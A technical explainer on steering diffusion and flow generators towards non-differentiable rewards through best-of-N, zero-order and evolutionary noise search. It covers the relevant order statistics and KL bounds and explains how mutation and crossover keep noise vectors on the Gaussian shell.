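# Evolutionary search and best-of-N for aligning generative models to non-differentiable rewards

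## Steering a generator with a reward that has no gradient

Best-of-N sampling and evolutionary search are ways to get better outputs from a trained generative model without changing the model. A generative model is a neural network that has learned to produce new images, videos, molecules or proteins resembling its training data. Its outputs are often not what the user wanted. An image may show four cats when the user asked for five, and a generated protein backbone may have a shape that no amino-acid sequence folds into. If a program can score a finished output with a single number, the reward, the user can use extra computation to find an output that scores well. Researchers call this inference-time alignment, where "alignment" means only raising whatever reward the user has chosen.

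Many useful rewards are non-differentiable. A computer can calculate them, but they have no usable gradient to show which small change to an output would raise the reward. Best-of-N and evolutionary methods can still use these rewards because they need only the reward's value. Best-of-N draws N independent outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. Evolutionary methods also generate and score many outputs, but they use the scores to decide what to try next.

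The main alternative to search is fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights until its ordinary outputs score higher. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) report in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* that one such method, DDPO, takes about 56 hours on a single GPU. The fine-tuned model then generates at normal speed, whereas a search has to start again for every output. But each new reward requires more fine-tuning, while a search can switch rewards immediately.

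### From noise to output

Diffusion models and flow models generate data from random noise. To build a diffusion model, researchers add more and more Gaussian noise to real examples until nothing recognisable is left, and train a network to reverse the process. The network estimates the direction in which a noisy sample becomes more probable. To generate new data, a program called a sampler starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time.

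Flow models also turn noise into data, but more directly. Training pairs each real example x₁ with a random noise vector x₀ and gives the network points on the straight line between them, x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁. The network learns to predict the velocity along that line, x₁ − x₀. To generate a sample, the sampler starts at a new noise vector and follows the predicted velocities from t = 0 to t = 1. The number of steps varies widely between models. *Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models* (Schweiger, Cremers and Ram, 2026) uses 50 steps for the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5, 8 for the faster SDXL-Lightning, and 400 for the protein model Proteina.

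Some samplers add fresh random noise at every step, and others do not. In DDIM, a popular sampler for diffusion models, the setting η controls this. When η is above zero, two runs from the same starting noise give different images. When η = 0, the only randomness is in the starting noise, so the same starting noise and prompt always give the same image.

The whole generator is then a function f that maps an initial noise vector z to a finished output f(z). Scoring that output gives a single number, R(f(z)). A search method can treat the mapping from z to R(f(z)) as a black box, supplying noise vectors and observing their rewards, as long as the generator lets the user choose the noise vector.

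The vector can be long. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which like many image models works in a compressed space, makes a 512-by-512 image from 16,384 random numbers, and SDXL-Lightning makes a larger one from 65,536. The molecule generator EquiFM uses only 291, and Proteina uses three for each residue (amino-acid position) in the protein chain.

Samplers that add noise at intermediate steps fit the same description if z includes all the added noise. Tang and colleagues do this, which gives them finer control over the image but multiplies the length of z by roughly the number of steps. Schweiger and colleagues point out that deterministic sampling gives search a clear sense of locality, because a small change to a good noise vector tends to produce a similar image. It therefore makes sense to search near the best vectors found so far.

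### Maximising the reward, or reweighting the model

The simplest statement of the task is to find the noise vector with the highest reward while the weights stay fixed:

z* = arg max R(f(z))

A softer version starts from p(x), the model's own distribution over outputs, and shifts probability towards outputs with high rewards:

p*(x) = p(x) · exp(R(x)/α) / C

Here C is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, and α sets how strongly the reward counts. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025) interpret the two factors as naturalness and functionality in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*. Among all distributions, p* also maximises the average reward minus α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

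To see the effect of α, suppose 90% of a model's images have reward 0 and the other 10% have reward 1. With α = 1, the images with reward 1 rise from 10% to about 23% of the reweighted distribution. With α = 0.2, they make up about 94%. As α shrinks towards zero, nearly all the probability moves to the highest-scoring outputs the model can produce.

With a deterministic sampler, the reweighting can be applied entirely to the noise. If we multiply the Gaussian density of each noise vector by exp(R(f(z))/α), normalize, and sample from the result, the unchanged generator's outputs follow p* exactly. This works because all noise vectors that lead to the same output receive the same factor, so the probability of that output is scaled by that factor too. *Noise Hypernetworks* (2025) contains a proof, and Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026) build a method on the same identity in *Noise-Space Reward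 Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*. They train a small second model to produce the reweighted noise, which moves the computation for searching into training.

Maximising the reward and sampling from p* give different results in practice. Maximisation yields a single output, and its formula has no term for the probability of the noise. An optimiser can therefore drift towards vectors that a Gaussian would almost never produce, since nearly all Gaussian noise lies in a thin shell around the origin, and the network was not trained on such vectors. Sampling from p* yields varied outputs, each still weighted by its probability under the original model. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) defines alignment as either sampling from p* or finding its mode, the single most probable output. The mode can differ from the output with the highest reward because it also depends on p(x). Best-of-N and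 most evolutionary methods seek the highest reward and rely on other means to keep the noise plausible.

### The rewards and the benchmarks

A handful of rewards appear throughout the research.

| Reward | What it scores | Usable gradient? |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | How well an image suits its prompt, according to a network that learned from human preferences. Scores outside −2 to 2 are rare. | Yes |
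| HPSv2 | Also a learned model of human preference, on a much narrower scale: good images usually get 0.25 to 0.35. | Yes |
| CLIP score | How closely image and prompt match, according to CLIP, a network that represents pictures and text in the same space. | Yes |
| Aesthetic score | How attractive an image looks. The prompt plays no part. | Yes |
| JPEG size | The size of the image file after compression. Usually the aim is a small file. | No: compression involves rounding |
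| GenEval checks | Whether an object detector finds the objects, counts, colours and positions that the prompt specifies. | No: the result is pass or fail |
| Protein designability | Whether some amino-acid sequence is likely to fold into the generated backbone. | No: the calculation passes through a discrete sequence |

JPEG size and the GenEval checks lack a useful gradient for much the same reason. The JPEG algorithm rounds numbers to whole values, so a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the file size unchanged and occasionally makes it jump. A detector's count of cats behaves the same way. The slope of such a reward is zero between jumps and undefined at them, so the gradient gives no direction to move in.

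In the pipeline that Schweiger and colleagues use to compute designability, a program called ProteinMPNN proposes an amino-acid sequence for the generated backbone, and a second network, ESMFold, predicts how that sequence would fold. The pipeline then measures the typical distance d, in ångströms, between the predicted and generated structures. The reward is exp(−d), so a perfect match scores 1, and the usual threshold for a designable protein, 2 Å, corresponds to about 0.135. The chain of derivatives breaks at the amino-acid sequence because its letters are discrete and can't change by tiny amounts. The same problem is common elsewhere in science. Uehara and colleagues mention physics simulations and learned predictors that take molecular fingerprints (lists of the substructures in a molecule) as input.

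A "yes" in the table assumes access to the scoring network. If a company offers the network only through an online interface that returns a number, the gradient is unavailable in practice. Tang and colleagues simulate this case by treating the aesthetic score as if they could only query it.

Many of the experiments on image models take their prompts from two collections. DrawBench has 200 prompts in 11 categories, which test things like counting, composition and rare requests. Open Image Preferences has longer, more detailed prompts. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Evolutionary Algorithms* (Jajal, Eliopoulos and colleagues, 2025) uses both, with a random subset of 60 prompts for some additional experiments.

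### What a gradient buys, and what it costs

When every part of the pipeline is differentiable, gradient ascent on the reward can improve z. Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), the method of Tang and colleagues, starts from random noise z, generates an image and scores it. Automatic differentiation then works backwards from the reward, through the scoring network and every sampling step, to compute how a small change in each coordinate of the noise would affect the reward. A standard optimiser adjusts the noise slightly to raise the reward, and the cycle repeats.

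Without steering, Stable Diffusion 1.5 has an average aesthetic score of 5.37. Three minutes of DNO per image raised it to 7.20, while ten minutes of best-of-N raised it to 6.53. DDPO reached 7.18, about the same as DNO, after 56 hours of fine-tuning. The gradient gives DNO a direction for every coordinate at once, whereas best-of-N gets only a single reward value for each image.

DNO needs a lot of memory. Backpropagation normally stores the intermediate results of the whole computation, and 50 passes through a large network produce far too many to hold. DNO therefore uses gradient checkpointing, which stores a few of the results and recomputes the others when needed, but a run still took 15 to 20 GB. Jajal and colleagues found that DNO used 2.2 to 4.1 times as much memory as evolutionary methods, and that it ran out of memory on an 80 GB GPU once they processed 16 images together.

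A gradient does not guarantee a better result either. After 15 optimisation steps on DrawBench, DNO reached an average ImageReward of 0.71 in the same study, while the best of 240 random images reached 1.41. The most likely explanation for the conflict with the earlier result is the short run, since DNO improves slowly and steadily, though the rewards also differ. But Schweiger and colleagues found a related weakness in another gradient method, OC-Flow, when they used it to generate molecules with several target chemical properties at once. It ended further from the targets than random search did, and the share of stable molecules fell from 88% to 68%. They suspect that the gradients for different properties conflicted.

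Gradients are also local, so following even a correct one can lead to a mediocre result. In *Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a two-dimensional toy problem with three clusters of outputs, where the reweighted distribution should place 67% of its samples in one cluster. Gradient steps put only 38% there, because many samples settled in whichever cluster was nearby. Their method, which uses only reward values, put 70% there. The toy problem shows how gradient steps can fall short, but real noise spaces have thousands of dimensions.

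DNO in its basic form cannot run if the reward has no gradient. For this case, Tang and colleagues' best variant nudges the noise several times and estimates the reward's gradient from how the images and their rewards change. It still uses the true gradient for the generator. On both JPEG size and the aesthetic score, this was much faster than estimating the gradient of the whole pipeline from reward values. But it needs the generator's internals and enough memory for backpropagation. When the generator is itself a black box, or is too large to backpropagate through, only pairs of noise vectors and rewards are available.

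### Three ways to count the cost

Any of these methods can raise the reward further by running longer, so a comparison means little until it fixes a budget. Researchers count budgets in three ways:

- Reward evaluations: how many times the method scores an output.
- Network function evaluations: how many times the generator's network runs. One image from a 50-step sampler costs 50.
- Wall-clock time: how long the search takes on a given machine.

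Two methods can compare very differently depending on whether compute is measured in network evaluations, reward evaluations or running time. Schweiger and colleagues compared FK-Steering and DTS* on Stable Diffusion 1.5, giving each about 20,000 network evaluations per prompt. FK-Steering is a particle method, which copies promising half-finished images and drops poor ones. DTS* is a tree search over the denoising steps. FK-Steering used 2,400 reward evaluations and took 234 seconds, while DTS* used 503 and took 925 seconds. FK-Steering scores images at many points along the way but is faster because it handles them in large batches. The tree search proceeds mostly one step after another, which leaves much of the GPU idle.

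Counting network evaluations also tends to make gradient methods look more efficient than they are, because the count can leave out the backward pass. In a test by Shin and colleagues on a one-step image model, best-of-32 took 32 network evaluations and 2.51 seconds, while the gradient method ReNO took 13 evaluations and 2.42 seconds.

Whether the number of generator runs or the number of reward evaluations matters more depends on the reward. Measuring the size of a JPEG file takes almost no compute, so the generator uses most of the total. Each designability score requires a run of ESMFold, which has about 3 billion parameters, while the protein generator has roughly 60 million but runs 400 times per protein. If the reward is a person's judgement or a laboratory test, the number of reward evaluations is close to being the only count that matters.

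## Best-of-N and zero-order search

Best-of-N is the simplest way to use extra computation to increase reward, and researchers compare most other methods to it. It draws N noise vectors independently from the standard Gaussian, runs the generator on each, and returns the output with the highest reward. With a 50-step sampler, best-of-100 requires 100 reward evaluations and 5,000 network evaluations.

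### What N draws buy

Because the draws are independent, basic probability tells us how good the winner is likely to be. Suppose we want an output in the top fraction q of everything the model makes for a given prompt. One draw misses with probability 1 − q, and all N draws miss with probability (1 − q)^N. So

P(at least one output in the top q) = 1 − (1 − q)^N

We need about 60 draws to have a 95% chance of at least one output in the top 5%, about 300 for the top 1%, and about 3,000 for the top 0.1%.

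The formula also covers pass-or-fail rewards such as the GenEval checks, where q is the model's success rate on a single draw. If one image in ten shows the five cats the user asked for, 22 draws produce at least one correct image about 90% of the time. If only one in 10,000 does, 100 draws produce a correct image about 1% of the time.

For a reward on a continuous scale, we can also ask how high the best score will be. Let F(r) be the fraction of ordinary outputs that score at most r. The best of N scores at most r only if all N do, which has probability F(r)^N. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the expected best therefore lies e_N standard deviations above the mean, where

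e_N = N ∫ x · Φ(x)^(N−1) · φ(x) dx

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general version of this integral, for any rank. The integral has no simple solution but is easy to evaluate by computer. The expected maximum is about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for N = 10, 2.51 for N = 100 and 3.24 for N = 1,000. The first tenfold increase in N therefore adds 1.54 standard deviations, the second adds 0.97 and the third adds 0.73. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives only 6.45 for ten billion draws.

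Real rewards are not exactly normal. ImageReward rarely exceeds 2, so its gains shrink faster near the top than they would under a normal distribution, while a reward with a long upper tail would keep improving at larger N. Gains also depend on the reward's standard deviation. If a generator makes nearly the same image from every noise vector, the best of N samples will score little higher than the average.

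### How far best-of-N moves the outputs

Best-of-N changes the distribution of outputs by always choosing the sample with the highest reward. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the model's distribution and p_N is the distribution of the chosen samples, the KL divergence is the average of log(p_N(x)/p(x)) over samples x from p_N. It is zero if the two distributions are identical.

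For best-of-N we can work it out directly. Suppose that no two outputs tie. An output x wins if one of the N draws produces it and the other N − 1 all score lower, so

p_N(x) = N · F(R(x))^(N−1) · p(x)

F is never more than 1, so no output becomes more than N times likelier than before. To find the average logarithm of the ratio, note that F(R(x)) for a random draw is uniform between 0 and 1. For the winner it is the largest of N uniform numbers, whose logarithm averages −1/N. The result is

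KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

This formula is only an upper bound, although researchers often treated it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showing that ties can make the true value much smaller. In their example, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and the reward favours 1. Best-of-N can at most make the model output 1 every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. Their proof covers models with finitely many possible outputs, such as language models. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extended the bound to continuous outputs, such as images.

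Beirami and colleagues want a small divergence because it implies that the model largely keeps its original capabilities. Best-of-N can make any output at most N times more likely, which limits how often it returns rare flaws. Suppose one image in a million is garbled but mistakenly receives a very high reward. Best-of-100 will return such an image at most once in 10,000 tries. But the limit offers little protection against flaws already common in the model's outputs. If the reward favours over-stylised images and the model often makes them, best-of-N will find them quickly.

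Mroueh also proved that if the reward's tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no method with KL divergence D can raise the average reward by more than σ√(2D). The table compares best-of-N with this bound for normally distributed rewards.

| N | Expected gain of best-of-N | KL divergence | Largest gain possible at that divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54σ | 1.40 | 1.67σ |
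| 100 | 2.51σ | 3.62 | 2.69σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 5.91 | 3.44σ |

Best-of-N achieves more than 90% of the possible gain in each row. For rewards like these, a cleverer search can't get much more reward without moving further from the model's own distribution, but it can save computation. For example, best-of-N would need about 20,000 draws to reach an average gain of 4σ, which requires a divergence of at least 8 with any method.

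### Why it is a strong baseline

Best-of-N is easy to run. The N generations are independent, so they can run in parallel on as many GPUs as the user has. N is the only setting to tune. The scale of the reward doesn't matter, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. Every candidate is an ordinary sample from the model, so the search can't drift towards noise unlike what the generator was trained on. Best-of-N also works when the generator adds fresh noise at every step or doesn't let the user choose the noise.

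The weakness of best-of-N is that it doesn't use the scores until all the samples are drawn. The hundredth noise vector comes from the same distribution as the first, even if one region scored well in the first 99 draws. The chance that the hundredth draw beats all the others is 1%.

Zero-order search can do better than best-of-N only if noise vectors near a good one also tend to score well. Klein checked this in *Noise Search for Inference Time Reward Optimization with Diffusion Models*, using a prompt for concept art of a cyberpunk vehicle. Starting from one noise vector, Klein gradually blended in others along two directions and scored the resulting images. ImageReward, CLIP score and JPEG compression all changed fairly smoothly, though CLIP score changed the least smoothly.

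### Zero-order search

Zero-order search makes use of this smoothness. The name means that it needs only the values of the reward and none of its derivatives. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, describe it as follows:

1. Draw one Gaussian noise vector, called the pivot.
2. Pick N candidates at a fixed distance λ from the pivot, in random directions.
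3. Generate an output from each candidate and score it.
4. Make the best candidate the new pivot, and go back to step 2.

After K rounds, the search has used K × N reward evaluations. N is usually much smaller here than in best-of-N, often 2 or 4. The candidates within a round can run in parallel, but the rounds have to run one after another.

Zero-order search is a simple evolution strategy. The pivot is the single parent, and the N candidates are its offspring, each produced by a random mutation that places it on a sphere of radius λ around the pivot. The best candidate becomes the next parent and the centre of the next sphere. More developed evolution strategies also adapt the size of the mutations, and many use information from the losing candidates as well as the winner.

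The order statistics above help to explain why a small N is enough. Over a short distance the reward is roughly linear, so the changes in reward from random steps are roughly normal. The best of 4 steps gains about 1.03 standard deviations of that change, and the best of 16 gains 1.77. Splitting the same 16 evaluations into four rounds of 4 gains about 4.1 standard deviations in total. In experiments on ImageNet, Ma and colleagues found that raising N had only a marginal effect, and that 4 candidates seemed to be enough.

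But the search can easily get stuck near its starting point. One cause is a local peak, where every nearby vector scores lower than the pivot although much better ones exist elsewhere. Another is a pass-or-fail reward. If the first image and all its neighbours have four cats instead of five, every candidate scores zero, and the scores don't indicate which way to move.

Zero-order search may stay close to its starting noise even when the reward keeps rising. In the 16,384 dimensions of Stable Diffusion 1.5's noise, two unrelated Gaussian vectors lie about 181 units apart. Random steps in so many dimensions are almost at right angles to each other, so K steps of length λ cover a distance of only about λ√K. Twenty steps of length 10 move the search about 45 units, a quarter of the distance to an unrelated vector. The result therefore depends heavily on the first draw, which is no better than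 average.

Larger steps help with this, but they make each candidate less like the pivot. At the extreme, the candidates have nothing in common with it, and the method becomes best-of-N in rounds. Schweiger and colleagues describe the two methods as opposites, since random search explores globally without refining what it finds, while zero-order search refines without exploring.

### Random search against local search

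Ma and colleagues introduced zero-order search because they were worried about best-of-N, which they call random search. They had tested best-of-N on a model that generates images for ImageNet's categories, rewarding each image for how confidently a classifier recognised the intended category. As N grew, the individual images kept improving, but the full set became less varied because selection favoured the kind of image in each category that the classifier recognised most confidently. This eventually worsened the set's FID, a standard measure of how closely a collection of generated images resembles real ones.

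Zero-order search reduced this problem because each image stays close to its own random starting point. Small steps gave slightly worse results for the same computation, but with large steps, FID began to worsen after about 1,000 network evaluations.

The results were different with text prompts. These experiments used the image model FLUX.1-dev and the DrawBench prompts. Each method had 2,880 network evaluations per prompt, enough for 96 images, and zero-order search used two candidates per round. As a separate check on quality, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash graded the final images out of 100.

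| Reward used in the search | Reward: no search | Reward: random | Reward: zero-order | Grade: random | Grade: zero-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 5.79 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 86.04 | 85.90 |
| CLIP score | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 86.15 | 85.48 |
| ImageReward | 0.97 | 1.58 | 1.50 | 87.09 | 86.22 |
| Average rank on all three | – | – | – | 88.18 | 87.25 |

Without any search, the grade was 84.29. Random search scored higher than zero-order search on every reward, and its images also got the higher grade each time. A third method, which searches over partly denoised images, did about as well as zero-order search. Ma and colleagues attribute random search's advantage to locality, since a local search has to use its budget improving a mediocre starting point.

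The grades also weaken the argument that local search is safer. The independent grader did not grade the images from zero-order search higher, as it should have if random search had won only by exploiting flaws in the rewards. In these experiments, staying local made large sets of images more varied but did not improve the quality of individual images.

Klein's *NoiseSearch* project compared random and local search, and local search did better. The project page dates the public release to April 20, 2024, nine months before the paper by Ma and colleagues. The project tested two local methods. Hill climbing blends the current noise vector with fresh noise and accepts the result only if it scores higher. Simulated annealing works the same way but sometimes accepts a worse vector, to escape local peaks. It does so with probability exp(Δ/τ), where Δ is the (negative) change in reward and τ is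 a temperature that falls during the search.

Klein ran each method for 50 steps per prompt on 100 prompts, using a fast version of Stable Diffusion that makes an image in two denoising steps.

| Method | ImageReward | CLIP score | JPEG compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image, no search | 0.43 | 0.265 | 13.3 |
| Best of 50 | 1.26 | 0.303 | 23.5 |
| Hill climbing | 1.40 | 0.313 | 24.4 |
| Simulated annealing | 1.38 | 0.307 | 24.6 |

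Most of the improvement comes from searching at all, and local search adds much less. Still, best-of-N may need a fair amount of extra computation to match that added gain. If ImageReward scores were normally distributed, best-of-N would need roughly 140 draws to match what hill climbing reached in 50. This is a rough estimate from a small experiment with one final image per prompt.

I think the different step sizes are the most likely reason local search won here and lost on FLUX, though the models and budgets also differ.

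Klein's hill climbing starts with pure fresh noise and multiplies the share of fresh noise by 0.92 at each step. The first nine candidates are at least half new, and the last is less than 2% new. The search therefore begins much like best-of-N and becomes local later, after it has had a chance to find a good region. Zero-order search on FLUX was local from the first round. Later methods also combine the two kinds of search. For example, the 2025 paper *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search* describes a search over the noise at each denoising step that explores widely at some noise levels and stays local at others.

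Small steps can raise the reward without visibly improving the image. When Klein fixed the share of fresh noise at 2.5%, hill climbing considerably raised the ImageReward of a picture of "delicious plate of food" through tiny changes that a person would hardly notice. Best-of-N is much less likely to find such changes because it never makes a series of small adjustments to one image.

### The choice of reward

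On FLUX, the choice of reward affected the average grade more than the choice of search method did. With random search, it ranged from 86.04 to 88.18 across rewards. Switching methods while keeping the reward the same changed it by at most 1.3 points.

Raising one reward also sometimes lowered another. When Ma and colleagues searched for a high aesthetic score, the CLIP score fell from 0.71 to 0.69, and searching for a high CLIP score lowered the aesthetic score from 5.79 to 5.68. The aesthetic score does not depend on the prompt, and the CLIP score depends little on visual quality. Searching with ImageReward, which was trained on broader human judgements, improved all the measures.

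The best reward depended on the task. Averaging each image's rank on the three rewards gave the highest grade on DrawBench. On T2I-CompBench, a set of prompts that tests whether images have the right colours, shapes, numbers and positions, ImageReward alone did better in all six categories. It raised the score for numbers of objects from 0.617 to 0.679. Searching by aesthetic score made the results worse in five of the six categories, which is probably why including it in the average lowered the scores.

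### Two meanings of "random search"

In research on diffusion noise, "random search" means best-of-N. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to control something such as a robot, it often means a method that estimates a direction. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, start with a controller whose parameters form a vector θ. They draw N random directions δ_k and test the controller after a small step ν forwards and backwards along each one. Then they update the parameters:

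θ ← θ + (α/N) · Σ [r(θ + νδ_k) − r(θ − νδ_k)] · δ_k

Here r is the reward and α sets the size of the update. If the forward step scores higher than the backward step, θ moves forward; otherwise it moves backward. Every score affects the update, including the bad ones. The average of many such comparisons approximates the gradient of a smoothed version of the reward.

With a few refinements, this method matched the best existing ones on simulated walking robots and used at least 15 times less computation than the fastest competitor. That result is evidence for evolution strategies, which are close relatives of the method, but not for or against best-of-N. Mania and colleagues note that the algorithm is at least 50 years old and that different fields have rediscovered it under many names. Older work on optimisation adds to the confusion, because in 1963 L. A. Rastrigin used "random search"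 for a method that tries a random point at a fixed distance from the current one and moves there if it scores better. That method is close to zero-order search with one candidate per round.

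## Keeping evolved noise usable by the generator

Best-of-N always gives the generator ordinary Gaussian noise. An evolutionary search makes new noise vectors by mixing and altering old ones, and the simplest ways of doing this produce vectors unlike any the generator saw in training. The resulting images can be flat, grainy or completely black. Most evolutionary methods therefore include some way to keep the noise close to the kind the generator was trained on.

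### The Gaussian shell

Suppose a vector z consists of d independent standard normal numbers. Its squared length is

‖z‖² = z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d²

Each term has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). For Stable Diffusion 1.5, where d = 16,384, the squared length has mean 16,384 and standard deviation 181. Taking the square root gives a length of about 128 with a standard deviation of 0.7. More than 99% of noise vectors therefore have a length between 126 and 130 and lie in a thin shell around the origin, called the Gaussian shell.

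The standard deviation stays near 0.7 as d grows, so the shell gets thinner relative to its radius. Noise vectors vary in length by about 4% in EquiFM, where they have 291 numbers, and by about 0.6% in Stable Diffusion.

Almost no vectors lie near the origin, even though the Gaussian density is highest there, because the region around it contains very little space. The space at distance r grows as r^(d−1) while the density falls as exp(−r²/2), and their product peaks very close to r = √d.

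The generator's training uses only starting noise from this shell. In *Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image generation*, Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023) kept the direction of a noise vector fixed and changed its length. Stable Diffusion's images got worse as the length moved away from 128 in either direction. Their FID rose, and a classifier recognised the intended object less often. A likely reason is that the network receives the expected noise level as an input at each step. If the actual level differs, the network removes the wrong amount of noise, and the error carries into later steps.

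A small mismatch in the distribution of each coordinate can produce a large mismatch in the vector's length. *Synthetic Shifts to Initial Seed Vector Exposes the Brittle Nature* (2023) studies altered noise whose distribution overlaps more than 80% with the standard normal, and treats this as a mild change. But a normal distribution with standard deviation 1.2 overlaps about 91% with the standard normal, and a vector of 16,384 numbers drawn from it has a length of about 154, which is 36 standard deviations longer than usual.

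### How simple operations leave the shell

Averaging makes noise vectors too short. If x and y are independent noise vectors, each coordinate of (x + y)/2 has variance 1/2, because the two random values partly cancel. The length falls from about 128 to 128/√2, or about 90.

Repeatedly adding mutations makes the noise vectors too long. An additive mutation of size 0.1 adds a normal random number with standard deviation 0.1 to each coordinate, which raises the coordinate's variance by 0.01. The mutations are independent, so their variances add, and fifty mutations raise the variance from 1 to 1.5.

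| Noise vector for Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Typical length |
|---|---|
| Fresh Gaussian noise | 128 |
| Average of 2 independent vectors | 90.5 |
| Average of 25 independent vectors | 25.6 |
| After 1 additive mutation of size 0.1 | 128.6 |
| After 10 such mutations | 134 |
| After 50 such mutations | 157 |

Zero-order search has the same problem if it simply adds a step to the pivot. Twenty steps of length 10 would bring the pivot's length to about 136.

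The figures for mutation assume that selection ignores length. If the reward falls when an image looks wrong, selection will remove some of the longest vectors and slow the drift. A reward such as one for small JPEG files won't slow it this way, because a blank image makes a very small file. Genetic algorithms also often carry their best vectors over unchanged, so the final winner may have gone through fewer mutations than there were rounds.

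Jajal and colleagues rely on small additive mutations, typically of size 0.1, to keep the noise near the shell. This is reasonable for their short runs, because 15 mutations bring the noise vector's length to only about 137, but it is less safe over 50 rounds.

### A mutation that preserves the variance

A small change to the formula removes the drift. He, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Image and Video Generation via Test-Time Evolutionary Search*, shrink the parent slightly before adding the noise:

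z′ = √(1 − b²) · z + b · ε

Here ε is fresh Gaussian noise and b, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the mutation. If z is standard Gaussian, each coordinate of z′ has variance (1 − b²) + b² = 1, so z′ is standard Gaussian too. The child is a copy of the parent when b = 0 and a new random draw when b = 1.

The length stays right even if the parent is no longer a typical Gaussian vector, because ε is independent of everything the search has done so far. In high dimensions, ε is almost at right angles to any particular parent, so

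‖z′‖² ≈ (1 − b²)‖z‖² + b²d

If the parent has squared length d, so does the child, to within a small random error. If the parent's squared length differs from d, each mutation removes a fraction b² of the difference. With b = 0.1, the difference halves in about 69 mutations.

The formula also gives the step size. The cosine of the angle between parent and child is about √(1 − b²), which is 0.995 for b = 0.1 and 0.87 for b = 0.5. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, these mutations move the vector about 13 and 66 units, respectively, while unrelated vectors are about 181 units apart.

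Kim et al. build ZeNO on the same formula, with b = 0.1, and add a push towards higher reward. He et al. apply the formula only to the initial noise, because partly denoised states are not Gaussian.

### Crossover, and what its proof covers

Crossover combines two parents into a child. Uniform crossover copies each coordinate from one parent or the other at random, rather than averaging them. If the parents are X and Y, coordinate i of the child Z is X_i with probability p and Y_i otherwise.

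Jajal and colleagues prove that this preserves the Gaussian distribution. Let X and Y be independent standard Gaussian vectors, and let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal number is at most t. Then

P(Z_i ≤ t) = p · P(X_i ≤ t) + (1 − p) · P(Y_i ≤ t) = pΦ(t) + (1 − p)Φ(t) = Φ(t)

Each coordinate of the child is therefore standard normal. The coordinates are also independent, because the parents' coordinates are independent and the choice at each position is separate. So Z is a standard Gaussian vector. The paper concludes that uniform crossover keeps solutions within the shell.

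The proof assumes independent, unselected parents. This holds for the initial population, but not once the algorithm chooses parents by their rewards. The result can't hold throughout a successful search. If every child were a standard Gaussian vector, the children would score no better on average than fresh random draws, and the search would have no advantage over best-of-N.

Suppose an image scores well only if the first two coordinates of its noise have the same sign. Half of all fresh noise vectors meet this condition, but all the selected parents do. With p = 1/2, a child takes both coordinates from the same parent half the time, and the signs then match. Otherwise it takes one from each parent, and the signs match half the time. So 75% of the children have matching signs. Each coordinate on its own is still standard normal, but the two are no longer independent, so the children no longer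 follow the model's noise distribution.

The proof fails because of selection, not because the parents share ancestors. Uniform crossover keeps every number in its original position, so related parents would still produce Gaussian children if they had not been selected.

The child's length is much less sensitive to selection. With p = 1/2, its expected squared length is the average of the parents' squared lengths, whatever distribution the parents came from. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the random choice of coordinates makes the length vary with a standard deviation of only about 0.5, as long as no small group of coordinates has grown very large. Crossover therefore roughly preserves the parents' length in every round, even if that length is wrong. Two parents of length 157 have children of length about 157, so crossover can't correct drift caused by additive mutations.

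### Rotating a fixed vector

A search can also keep one noise vector z₀ fixed and look for a good way to rotate it. Jajal and colleagues let the evolutionary algorithm change the entries of a matrix A freely. A standard procedure, QR decomposition, then factors A into Q times R, where R is upper triangular and Q is orthonormal, meaning that QᵀQ is the identity matrix. They discard R and use z′ = Qz₀ as the new noise. The length cannot change:

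‖Qz₀‖² = z₀ᵀQᵀQz₀ = z₀ᵀz₀ = ‖z₀‖²

This holds exactly in every round, however strongly the search has selected Q. But a matrix acting on all 16,384 coordinates would have 268 million entries, so the method applies the decomposition only across the noise channels (four in Stable Diffusion 1.5). This makes the search computationally feasible, but it also means the search cannot reach much of the shell.

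The exact guarantee did not raise rewards overall. After 15 rounds on DrawBench, the genetic algorithm reached an average ImageReward of 1.53 by searching over transformations and 1.61 by searching over the noise directly. The two evolution strategies differed by only 0.05 and 0.02, in opposite directions. Over so few rounds, drift in the noise's length was probably not a serious problem for the direct search.

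### Rescaling

The most direct correction is to restore the length after each change:

z ← √d · z / ‖z‖

This removes the natural variation in length, but that variation is tiny. In *Linear combinations of latents in generative models*, Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024) rescaled ordinary noise vectors to the single most likely length and still got realistic images.

Kim and colleagues rescale the noise after every update because the push towards higher reward can change its length. They tested this step on the image model SDXL-Turbo with PickScore, another learned model of human preference. ZeNO scored 23.43 with rescaling and 23.01 without it. A version that moved only along the surface of the sphere scored 23.40, so the method of staying on the sphere mattered little. Best-of-N scored 23.08 with the same number of images, so in this test ZeNO beat it only when the noise was kept at the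 right length.

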